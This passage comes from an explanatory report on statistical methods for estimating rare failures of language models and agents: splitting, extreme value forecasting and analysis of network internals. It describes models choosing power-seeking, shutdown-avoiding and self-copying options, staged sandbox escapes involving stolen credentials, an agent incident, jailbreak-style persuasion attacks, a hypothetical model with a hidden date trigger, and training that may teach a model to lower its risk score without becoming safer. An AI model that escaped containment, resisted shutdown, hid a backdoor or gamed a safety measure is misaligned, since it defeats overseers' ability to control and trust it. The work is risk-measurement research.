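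Suppose that at the first checkpoint 990 of 1,000 partial answers look harmless and 10 look dangerous. Each group gets 500 continuations. Each continuation of a harmless-looking answer has a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002, and each continuation of a dangerous-looking one has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The dangerous-looking group now has 50 times as many continuations as it would have had without splitting, and each counts a fiftieth as much.

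This estimate is unbiased whatever the groups are. Consider a partial answer of weight w in a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to this answer with probability w/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the answer's copies carry an average total weight of

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

Regrouping therefore doesn't change the expected weight of any partial answer, and the original model writes all the text. So the estimate is right on average even if the groups are random.

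The groups do affect the variance. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that each regrouping contributes to it in proportion to

the sum over groups of (π²/a) × (U + V)

where π is the ordinary probability that a partial answer belongs to the group, and a is the group's share of the places. U measures how much the chance of the rare event changes unpredictably before the next checkpoint. V measures how much that chance differs among the members of the group. An ideal grouping puts together partial answers with exactly the same chance, so that V is zero. Under a poor one, V is large, and the random copying and discarding only adds noise.

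Liu and colleagues first tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a toxic story, which one prompt produced about 12 times in a million. They compared several groupings, using 14,336 stories per estimate. Some groupings used the model's *internal representations*, the numbers it computes while writing, for the early checkpoints and the toxicity score for later ones.

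| How the program grouped partial stories | Efficiency compared with naive sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 times |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 times |
| By the latest token's internal representation, then toxicity | 1.01 times |
| By the average internal representation, then toxicity | 2.16 times |

Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than no grouping, because a story's opening rarely reveals whether it will turn toxic. The best grouping roughly halved the number of stories needed. With five ideal levels, the same number of stories would have given a relative error of about 12%, but the actual estimates varied by about 155% between repetitions. However, only about 3% of them were zero, compared with the 84% that naive sampling would produce.

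The average of the best estimates was within 4.2% of a reference value, but this agreement is partly luck. The reference value came from about a million ordinary stories, only 13 of which were toxic, so its own relative error is about 28%.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The probabilities they reported for three categories ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough for naive sampling to measure well. With 1,024 answers per estimate, their method's estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26% on average. But in the two categories with the highest probabilities, the estimates varied at least as much between repetitions as naive ones would have.

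Weighted Ensemble also has an advantage if the definition of failure changes after the test. In another story experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about six times as common, and reused the old samples. Weighted Ensemble's new estimates came within 14% of the reference. Two methods based on altered proposals, including the steering method of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples concentrated on the original event. A developer who later decides to count blocked attempts as failures could reuse old runs in the same way.

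### A progress score learned from labelled failures

*SCARCE* (June 2026) combines subset simulation with a score built from data. In the main experiment, one language model tried to persuade another to give harmful answers in a 20-turn conversation, and a third model, Llama-Guard, judged the answers. The score came from Llama-Guard's internal representation of each answer. The best version of the score was the answer's position along the direction in which these representations varied most.

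A high score does not guarantee that an answer is harmful, so the researchers converted one probability into the other:

P(harmful) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that score highly. Measuring them requires labelled failures, and the values depend on the type of failure. When the researchers switched to another style of attack but kept the old values, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they measured precision and recall again. A developer whose agent has never failed has no examples from which to measure either value.

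The main result is a mean error of 2.6%, but the reference probabilities were uncertain by 27.9% on average. The formula also returns the reference exactly if the same answers supply all three quantities, so close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on new answers. The failures were not rare to begin with, since the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The researchers multiplied that rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, which ranged from one in ten to one in 1,000 for the 2.6% figure.

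A simpler experiment with images of handwritten digits provides better evidence for learned scores. The researchers altered each image slightly and estimated how often a classifier then misread it. Testing a million alterations per image gave an average error rate of about 4.0 in 1,000. Subset simulation gave 9.6 in 1,000 with a conventional score and 4.0 in 1,000 with the learned scores.

The researchers also prove a bound, assuming that the estimate of each level's probability is on average no higher than the true value. The ratio of the whole estimate to the true probability then averages at most 1, so the estimate is 20 or more times too high at most 5% of the time. The same limit holds for all levels together, even if the program stops early. After an estimate of one in a million, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least one in 20 million. But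 a developer needs an upper limit on the true probability before release, and the bound doesn't provide one, since even a method that always returned zero would satisfy it.

### Rewriting complete texts

Dorman and colleagues (February 2026) also use a score to reach rare outputs, but they neither set levels nor copy partial texts. Their program, which the previous section described, accepts or rejects each new ending so that, after many steps, a text with score S appears with probability proportional to

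e^(bS) × its ordinary probability

They increase b in ten stages to reach higher scores. Afterwards they combine the samples from all stages and use importance weights to recover the original distribution.

Dorman and colleagues ran their main tests on TinyStories-8M, an even smaller story model, with texts of 100 tokens. One score was a readability index based on the lengths of words and sentences. With about 400 million tokens for each method, direct sampling reached only the range of readability found in the training stories, while their method went well beyond it and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. Many of the extreme texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model still gave them fairly high probabilities. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the lowest estimates by almost their full value, so these are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

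Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has independently checked those lowest values. They attribute the method's failure on events rarer than about 10^−5 to its changing one text a little at a time, which makes it hard to find separate, isolated ways for an event to occur. The readability index changes gradually from text to text, but an event that either happens or doesn't has no intermediate values to guide the search. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such events need a stand-in score that varies smoothly. A containment failure is such an event, so an agent developer would have to construct a score for it.

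### A score for a sandboxed agent

For the four-stage escape described earlier, a score could use events that the sandbox already logs:

| Stage of the escape | Signs in the record of the run |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Permission errors, scans of ports, reading the sandbox's own settings |
| Obtaining a credential | A password or access key appears in a tool's output or in the agent's notes |
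| Opening an outside connection | Attempts to reach an address that the task does not involve |
| Using the connection | A request to an unauthorised system succeeds, which counts as failure |

If runs rarely complete a stage, dividing it into smaller levels would help. The score could also count how many of the things needed for a containment failure the agent has at once, since a credential is more dangerous when the agent also has a way out.

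The ideal score is the probability that a run will fail, given everything that has happened in it so far. Yang and colleagues note that calculating this is no easier than the original problem, because its value before the first step is p. Splitting still works with a rougher score. With fixed levels, an inaccurate score increases the variance of the estimate but doesn't bias it. The toxicity result is a reason not to score an agent only by how badly it has behaved so far, because a run can look harmless until shortly before it fails.

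The score should also account for timers. Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) found in *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* that splitting fails if the score ignores timers and the system's failures depend on a rare combination of them. One of their examples is a power supply that fails only if the backup breaks down before the mains. Without the timers, two runs in which both parts still work get the same score, even though in one of them the backup may already be due to break down first.

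An agent's state includes similar deadlines, such as when an access key expires or how many steps remain. An agent that finds a key at step 1,990 of 2,000 has less time to use it than one that finds it at step 300. Dengler and colleagues (2026) also use elapsed time to stop runs that can no longer reach the failure before the deadline, which saves computation without missing any failures.

### Failures that skip levels, and scores that miss the danger

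Copying helps only if failing runs pass through intermediate levels. Suppose an agent has two ways to fail, each with probability one in a million. One passes through the six levels of the earlier example. The other is a single unusual command in an otherwise ordinary run. With 1,000 initial runs per test, only about one test in 1,000 will include that command at the first stage. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all tests will give about one in a million, half the true value. The rare test that includes the command will give around one in 1,000.

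A developer can reduce such jumps by splitting within a step, while the model is still writing a command. The score then has to reflect the danger of a half-written command. Importance sampling may help with the remaining jumps by estimating the chance of failure soon after a saved state. Splitting can estimate how often agents reach such states and provide a sample of them to start from.

A score can also work badly if it gives the same value to states with very different chances of ending in failure. Suppose one in 1,000 of the runs that reach the first level has found an administrator's password, and these runs account for 80% of all failures, but the score doesn't depend on whether a run has the password. If about 100 runs reach the first level in each test, 90% of tests will include no run with the password, and their estimates will typically be a fifth of the true value. Estimates from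 the other 10% will average nearly nine times the true value.

The developer cannot detect this from one test, because the remaining runs can still pass each level at a steady rate. Ten independent repetitions would have a 61% to 63% chance of including at least one run with the password. If one repetition gave an estimate far above the rest, that would be a reason to look at its runs. Discarding the estimate as an outlier would be a mistake, because that repetition contains most of the failures that the others missed.

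### What has to be saved and restored

Each copy must start from exactly the state the original run had reached. For text generation, saving the text so far is enough. An agent has also changed its environment, so the state of the environment must be saved too.

| Part of the state | What the copy needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The same contents, in a private version | One copy's changes appear in another's run |
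| Processes | The same programs running, with the same memory | A server or an open session disappears |
| Clocks | The same apparent time and remaining time limits | Keys expire early, or the agent notices a gap |
| Remote services | A separate version of every account and database | Copies interfere with each other |
| Agent memory | The same conversation, notes and summaries | The copy is no longer the agent that reached this point |

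Randomness is an exception, because each copy needs new random choices. If the restored programs contain a saved random-number generator, the developer has to give it a different seed in each copy, or the environment will behave identically in all of them.

Files and processes are now fairly easy to copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can restore a sandbox in milliseconds and start many copies from one checkpoint. Remote services are harder to copy, and *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that handles them by recording how to reverse each change. For a database, the program saves the old contents of a row before the agent edits it, and refuses requests it cannot undo. In system and database administration tasks, saving and restoring states added 1% to 3% to the completion time.

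Undoing changes lets a developer return to an earlier point, but it doesn't let two copies use the service at the same time. Their system therefore blocks a copied sandbox from using such a service unless the service can create separate branches. A developer could run the copies one after another, undoing the changes each time, or replace the service with a simulated one. Neither option works for the public internet, where other people may already have seen or acted on what the agent did.

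Guo and colleagues also keep the agent's memory when they return to an earlier state, so that it can learn from failed attempts. In splitting, each copy should start with only the memory the agent had at that state. A copy that remembers what other copies tried is a different agent from the one in deployment, so its failure rate shouldn't be included in the product that estimates the overall failure rate.

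### Evidence from real agents

The splitting results for language models described above all come from text. Weighted Ensemble estimated the rates of toxic stories and harmful answers, and *SCARCE* dealt with conversations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive splitting to a model's internals to estimate the chance of a particular next token, and leaves failures over several steps to future work. None of these studies estimated how often an agent with tools crosses a boundary, and none had to restore the state of a computer system.

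Developers already branch real agents mid-task for other purposes. *SPROUT* (2026) does this to train software-engineering agents. Each attempt has its own small virtual machine, and the program saves all of the machine's files and the agent's context after every turn. It can then restore any eligible turn and let the agent continue differently. *SPROUT* forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk and the machine's memory doesn't need to be saved. A developer who used this setup to estimate containment failures would exclude any escape that needs a background process. Anthropic's restarts of the Opus 4.7 incident also branched a real agent, but they began from a run that had already gone wrong, so they could not measure how often runs reach that point.

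## Extreme value methods: extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Extreme value methods use only ordinary runs, unlike splitting, which copies runs selected by a progress score. The developer scores each run by how close it came to a containment failure, fits a curve to the highest scores, and extends the curve to the score at which a failure would occur. Hydrologists use the same methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

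The score has to be continuous, or close to it. If the developer records only whether each run failed, 3,000 clean runs produce 3,000 zeros. Those zeros have no tail to fit, and they support only the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate.

### Two limit theorems

The average of many independent draws tends towards a normal distribution, whatever the single draws look like, within broad limits. A similar result holds for the largest draw. Let M be the highest of n independent scores from one distribution. Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko proved that if M settles on any non-trivial distribution as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that distribution has the form

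P(M ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. To use the theorem, a developer could divide the runs into blocks, such as days of testing, keep the highest score from each block, and fit the three parameters to these *block maxima*.

That discards most of the data. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan covers every score above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the chance that a score X above u exceeds it by more than y is approximately

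P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as for block maxima, though σ generally differs. If a containment failure corresponds to a score y above u, the failure probability is the share of runs that score above u multiplied by this expression.

The shape parameter ξ determines how fast high scores become rare. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional σ, and the maxima follow a *Gumbel* distribution. When ξ is positive, the distribution has a *Fréchet* tail, which falls only as a power of the score, so a new record can be far above the old one. When ξ is negative, the *Weibull* case, scores have a finite upper limit.

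Suppose one run in 100 scores above u, σ is 1, and a containment failure requires a score 10 above u.

| Shape ξ | Score that one run in 3,000 exceeds | Expected failures in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | u + 2.9 | 0 |
| −0.05 | u + 3.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | u + 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | u + 3.7 | 3 |
| 0.1 | u + 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | u + 4.9 | 41 |

A test of 3,000 runs would give similar results in every row, with about 30 scores above u and the highest typically 3 to 5 above it, but the forecasts range from no failures to 41. With 30 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 1/√30, or 0.18, so the fit can't reliably distinguish the rows. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 scores above u, or 40,000 runs. A developer can avoid estimating ξ by assuming a value, but then the forecast depends on that assumption.

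### A score for a model that has not failed

Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but p is continuous between 0 and 1 and can be measured without waiting for a failure. When the behaviour is one fixed sentence, the model's token probabilities give p directly, even if p is one in a billion.

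They convert p into a score with natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability p of one in a million has a score ψ of −2.6, 50% has a score of 0.4, and 99% has a score of 4.6. Because ψ has no upper limit as p approaches 1, extrapolating it never produces a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that ψ has a Gumbel-type tail, with ξ = 0, so that log S is a straight line for high scores:

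log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. The argument for this shape is an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls predictably as developers put in more optimisation. Searching through n queries for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Score the m test queries and select the ten highest scores.
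2. Estimate S for each of them from its rank. The third highest of 1,000 scores, for example, has an S of about 3 in 1,000.
3. Fit a and b by ordinary least squares, with log S as the outcome and ψ as the predictor.
4. To find Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n.

The last step gives

−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Substituting one formula into the other shows that −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law.

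For example, suppose that after 1,000 test queries the fitted line gives a probability of one in 100 million for the one-in-100 query and one in a million for the one-in-1,000 query. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −27.9, and each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.75.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
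| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

The paper's formula for Q(n) has log n − b where it should have log n + b. The minus sign does not follow from the line before it, and would change the forecast for a million queries from 0.3% to 99.5%.

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three measures of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which the table above shows. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. They estimate it by finding the n at which the forecast worst-query risk reaches that level and taking 1/n. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 1%.

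The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. A simulation estimates it by drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the rarest ones from the fitted line. For a million queries in the example, it is about 3%, ten times the worst-query risk, because the smaller probabilities of many other queries add up. This measure is closest to the chance of any containment failure in deployment.

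### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers split these into separate test and deployment sets. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, then compared the forecast with the measured value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

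The *log-normal* baseline, included for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and depends mostly on typical queries rather than the worst ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, one harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
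| Behaviour frequency, telling keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme value forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that were not within a factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

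The baseline's error for behaviour frequency rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. More data about typical queries made the normal curve more precise without making its tail more accurate. For this measure, modestly underestimating the highest scores means very greatly underestimating how often they occur.

These experiments used fixed sentences and keywords because calculating their probabilities takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing the keyword anywhere. The average forecast error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. With so few answers per query, only fairly high probabilities could be detected, so this forecasting problem was easier than the one with rare sentences.

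The experiment most relevant to agents concerned misaligned choices. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. One question asked the model to choose between analysing a government agency's existing policies and creating new ones that would shape how it governs. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

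Across all three kinds of question, the worst-query forecast was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. On questions where no tested system prompt had raised the probability above 50%, the forecast was wrong by 14 points and the baseline by 18. For random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The models picked options on a questionnaire rather than taking actions, and Jones and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect what a model would do in open-ended tasks.

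All of these forecasts extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, to deployment sets drawn from the same pool as the tests. The running example requires extrapolating to 333 times as many runs, which is within that range, but its runs are much longer and more varied than single answers.

### Estimating the risk of unseen queries without fitting a tail

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among new queries, using elicitation probabilities that they had estimated cheaply by importance sampling. If F(t) is the share of queries with a probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds t is

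1 − F(t)^n

This calculation has the same form as the chance of at least one failure in n runs. It is presented as an application of extreme value theory, but it takes F directly from the measured queries and does not use either limit theorem. It therefore cannot forecast a probability higher than the highest one in the test.

The researchers tested the method on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, using a random 30% as the test set and the other 70% as the deployment set. The forecasts agreed well with the measured risks. But each question had 25 rewordings, so the test set almost certainly included some version of every question. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but testing whether it can do the same for new questions would require keeping all the rewordings of a question in the same set.

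### Three sources of error in the fitted line

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the error in forecasts made from the ten highest scores into random noise, curvature of the tail, and kinds of input that the test happened to miss.

The forecast is noisy even if the tail is exactly straight. With ten scores, the best unbiased estimate of how fast scores rise has a standard error of about a third of the true value. In the earlier example, an error that large would move the forecast for a million queries from 1 in 340 to either 1 in 79 or 1 in 2,400. The usual way of assigning ranks to the scores also makes the line slightly too steep on average. When deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast on a straight tail equals the score expected from 4.6 times as many queries. This bias overstates the risk, which is the safer direction,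 and may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates.

Curvature makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because scores then rise faster than the line, and too high if the tail is lighter or has an upper limit. Using more than ten scores usually reduces the noise, but it makes the fit depend on less extreme scores and can increase the error from curvature. A generalised Pareto fit estimates ξ instead of setting it to zero, so it can follow some curved tails, but it adds the extra uncertainty described above.

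Neither change helps if the test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of input. Suppose a share ε of runs are of a rare, dangerous kind. The chance that m test runs include none of them but N deployed runs include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

In the running example, with 3,000 test runs and a million deployed ones, the chance that the test includes no dangerous runs is 74% if one run in 10,000 is dangerous and 97% if one in 100,000 is. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary runs. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecaster can predict scores on rare inputs if the scores on common inputs carry little information about them.

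They also tested the method on real user messages that a dataset had labeled toxic. Each message's score was based on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest measured probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. These forecasts used only 44 test messages, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the data. A line fitted to that much of the distribution may not describe its extreme tail.

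They propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, and change the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. They also trained an agent to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and scored it by its expected shortfall from the best possible result on each layout. The squared error fell 14-fold. Ordinary training for higher reward did about as well, with a 15-fold reduction.

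After the first attempts on the toxic messages, the models' replies to ordinary prompts were mostly asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left nearly all replies to ordinary prompts usable. Training requires scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks, so it cannot replace a large test the first time. It may also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer.

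### What could serve as a margin for an agent?

The developer needs a number that measures how close an agent came to crossing a boundary during a clean run. Several such measures are possible, but none covers every kind of containment failure.

| Possible score | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of a task | Repeat the task many times | 100 clean repeats cannot distinguish one in 1,000 from zero |
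| Probability of a forbidden command | Read the model's token probabilities at each step | Covers only commands the developer has listed |
| Use of a limited resource | Compare data sent, money spent or requests made with the limit | Works only for limits on quantities |
| A monitor's suspicion rating | Have another model rate each run from 0 to 100 | Ratings bunch on a few values and stop at 100 |
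| Stages of an escape completed | Count them in the sandbox's logs | Too few distinct values for a tail |

Repeating tasks would be the closest equivalent to the sampling experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it takes many runs. If the developer in the running example repeated each task 100 times, 3,000 runs would cover only 30 tasks, and the ten highest-scoring tasks would be a third of the sample. Reading token probabilities takes far fewer runs, because the developer could calculate at each step how likely the model was to use a particular credential without waiting for it to do so. However, this measures the danger only in situations that the test runs reached.

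Near misses are most informative when the same process produces both small and large scores. An agent with a daily spending limit of $100 that sometimes spends $95 might plausibly spend $101. But a software flaw that lets an agent out of its sandbox may produce no near misses, because the agent either tries the command that exploits the flaw or does not. Runs in which the agent never tries it may give no sign that the flaw exists. In Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7, a score based on contact with other systems could have stayed near zero for about the first 1,800 actions.

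In the earlier example, the agent is equally likely to fail gradually or through one unusual command. If the score reflects only the gradual route, even a perfect extreme value fit gives half the true failure rate. Splitting still gives the correct rate on average in this case. An extreme value fit is not guaranteed to do so, and averaging many repeated tests can leave the error in place.

A score can also rise without the risk rising. An agent on a machine with no network connection may try to reach outside addresses thousands of times without getting any closer to one. Extending the curve would then predict escapes that the missing connection makes impossible. The developer should check whether high scores precede failures, using older agents or weakened sandboxes in which failures are common enough to observe. Even then, the relationship between scores and failures may differ for a new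 exploit.

### When scores depend on each other

The basic forms of both limit theorems assume independent scores from one distribution. The scores of successive steps in an agent's run are not independent. An agent that starts probing its sandbox at step 300 will probably still be probing at step 301, so high scores come in clusters.

The *extremal index*, θ, measures this clustering. Suppose n scores exceed a very high threshold c times on average. If the scores were independent, the chance that none exceeded it would be about e^(−c). For many dependent sequences that are stationary, it is instead

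e^(−θc)

where θ is between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits the statistician Ross Leadbetter with making this idea precise. In the limit of high thresholds, θ is one divided by the average number of high scores in a cluster, as *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) explains. A value of 0.1 means clusters of ten.

A developer can estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of high scores, so forty high scores in eight clusters would give an estimate of 0.2. One method counts a cluster as finished once the score has stayed below the threshold for a chosen number of steps. Another divides the sequence into blocks and treats all the high scores in a block as one cluster. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) notes that the main drawback of the early estimators is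 that they depend on the choice of threshold.

For example, suppose one step in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, so a run of 2,000 steps has 0.2 high scores on average. If the high scores were independent, about 18% of runs would contain at least one. If they came in clusters of ten, only about 2% would. Ignoring the clusters therefore overstates the risk per run, provided the developer knows the true distribution of scores.

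In practice, the developer has to estimate that distribution, and clustered scores provide less information for doing so. The ten highest step scores might all come from one episode of probing. Keeping only the highest score in each cluster, or in each run, removes most of this problem. But runs may still resemble one another. If 50 repeats of one unusual scenario produce the ten highest scores, the fitted line describes that scenario rather than the tail across tasks.

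The extremal index also requires dependence to fade with distance, so that widely separated parts of the sequence are nearly independent. A flaw in a sandbox image shared by every run creates dependence that never fades. Either every run has the flaw or none does, and the probability of the flaw can't be inferred from any estimate of cluster size.

### When the distribution changes

Scores can also drift within a run, for example as the agent's context fills up or it runs short of time. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) cites earlier work on the difficulty of even defining an extremal index for such sequences in general. The usual repair for a trend is to let the parameters of the tail depend on measured conditions, or *covariates*. At step t, the scale could be

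σ(t) = σ₀ × e^(βt)

where the data determine σ₀ and β. The developer could add the type of task or the length of the context in the same way. Analysts often keep the shape ξ constant because there are too few extreme scores to estimate how it varies.

A small trend can have a large effect. Suppose the scale in the earlier example (ξ = 0, σ = 1, with a boundary 10 above the threshold) grows by 20% every 500 steps. After 1,500 steps it is 1.73, and a score above the threshold is 68 times as likely to reach the boundary as it was at the start. If the tests stop at step 500, the developer has to assume that the trend observed so far continues for another 1,000 steps. Testing some runs at full length would provide evidence about the later steps, though there would be few extreme scores at each stage.

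Covariates can also adjust for a known difference between test and deployment. If the developer records the type of each task and knows how common each type will be in deployment, they can combine the fitted tails in those proportions. This works only for types that appeared in the tests, and only if the agent behaves the same way on them in deployment.

If the developer can instead cap how much more common high scores are in deployment than in testing, Schwarzer and Niekum offer a simple correction. When every high score is at most ρ times as common in deployment, the developer can make the forecast for ρN runs instead of N. For example, if the only change is a fivefold increase in adversarial users, ρ is at most 5. The developer would then replace the earlier example's forecast for a million queries with one for 5 million, which raises it from 1 in 340 to about 1 in 120.

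The cap has to hold in the extreme tail, where no test data can check it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have very different one-in-N scores. If a new kind of run made up two in every million deployed runs, those measures would barely change, but a deployment of a million runs would have an 86% chance of including at least one.

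## Estimating from the network's internals

All the methods so far rely on running the agent or a model, whether under ordinary conditions, in altered form or from a saved state. They can completely miss a failure that needs a particular trigger if no run contains that trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes to analyse the network itself. A developer can read its *weights* (the parameters set in training) and its *activations* (its internal representations of an input). Liu and colleagues used activations to decide which partial texts to copy, but their program still had to generate the rare text. The more ambitious goal of ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is to estimate how often a bad output would occur without finding any input that produces it.

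### A trigger that no test contains

In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton illustrated the problem with a hypothetical model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. The model behaves well unless it is 2032, when it does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president. Nobody yet knows what a real article from 2032 will contain, so the model could pass any number of such tests.

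Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't guess. Suppose the model checks three details, and each randomised detail has a one in 1,000 chance of passing. If the testers draw the details independently, one article in a billion will pass all three checks, which is too few for naive sampling to find. But by analysing the network, the testers might find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and show that the model produces the bad output when all three are active. They could then measure how often each neuron is active and multiply the rates. With 100,000 articles, the relative error of the product would be about 17%.

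In 2032, nearly every article might trigger the model, so the failure rate could be far higher than one in a billion. The figure is still useful because it shows that the trigger exists. ARC argues that a harmless model would be far less likely to produce a complex harmful action by accident, so even a rough estimate could distinguish it from a harmful one. However, ARC acknowledges that the estimate will not reveal the danger if the testers' procedure for randomising articles can't produce an input that triggers the model.

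The multiplication is also valid only if the three neurons are active independently of one another. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example with three conditions that each hold one time in a million. All three hold one time in 10^18 if they are independent, but one time in a million, a trillion times more often, if they always occur together. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separate programs. ARC answers that the network's structure should justify treating conditions as independent.

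Estimating the probability of a failure can be much easier than finding an example of one. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to a text. If a model misbehaved only when the hash of its input began with 128 zeros, no feasible search would find such an input. But we can still estimate the probability of misbehavior by treating the bits as coin flips, which gives 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39.

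### Four ways to estimate the probability of one token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods on a problem small enough to check. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions that drew every token independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal digits, and another produced unconnected English words. The model always output the token with the highest *logit*, the number it computes for each possible next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

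The event was the model choosing a particular target token. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The methods being tested were limited to the compute needed to run about 65,000 inputs, usually too few to produce the target even once.

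Two of the methods use importance sampling, applied to the input instead of the model. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) calculates roughly how much each possible input token would raise the target's logit. At each position, it then draws tokens with probability proportional to

p(token) × e^(s/T)

where p is the token's ordinary probability, s is its average effect on the logit, and T controls the strength of the change. Because ITGIS draws each position separately, it can't favour combinations, such as inputs whose last two tokens match. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) can. It starts from one input, repeatedly proposes replacing a single token, and accepts or rejects the change so that inputs appear in proportion to

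p(input) × e^(target's logit/T)

Both methods still have to find inputs that produce the target. The other two use *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the activations or logits from ordinary inputs and extends it to values that never occurred. *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one, fits a normal distribution to the shortfalls, and estimates the chance of a shortfall of zero. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) has four steps:

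1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and save the activations from which it computes the logits.
2. Change the coordinates so that the components of these activations are uncorrelated.
3. Split each activation into a part a, which lies along one direction chosen to favour the target, and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

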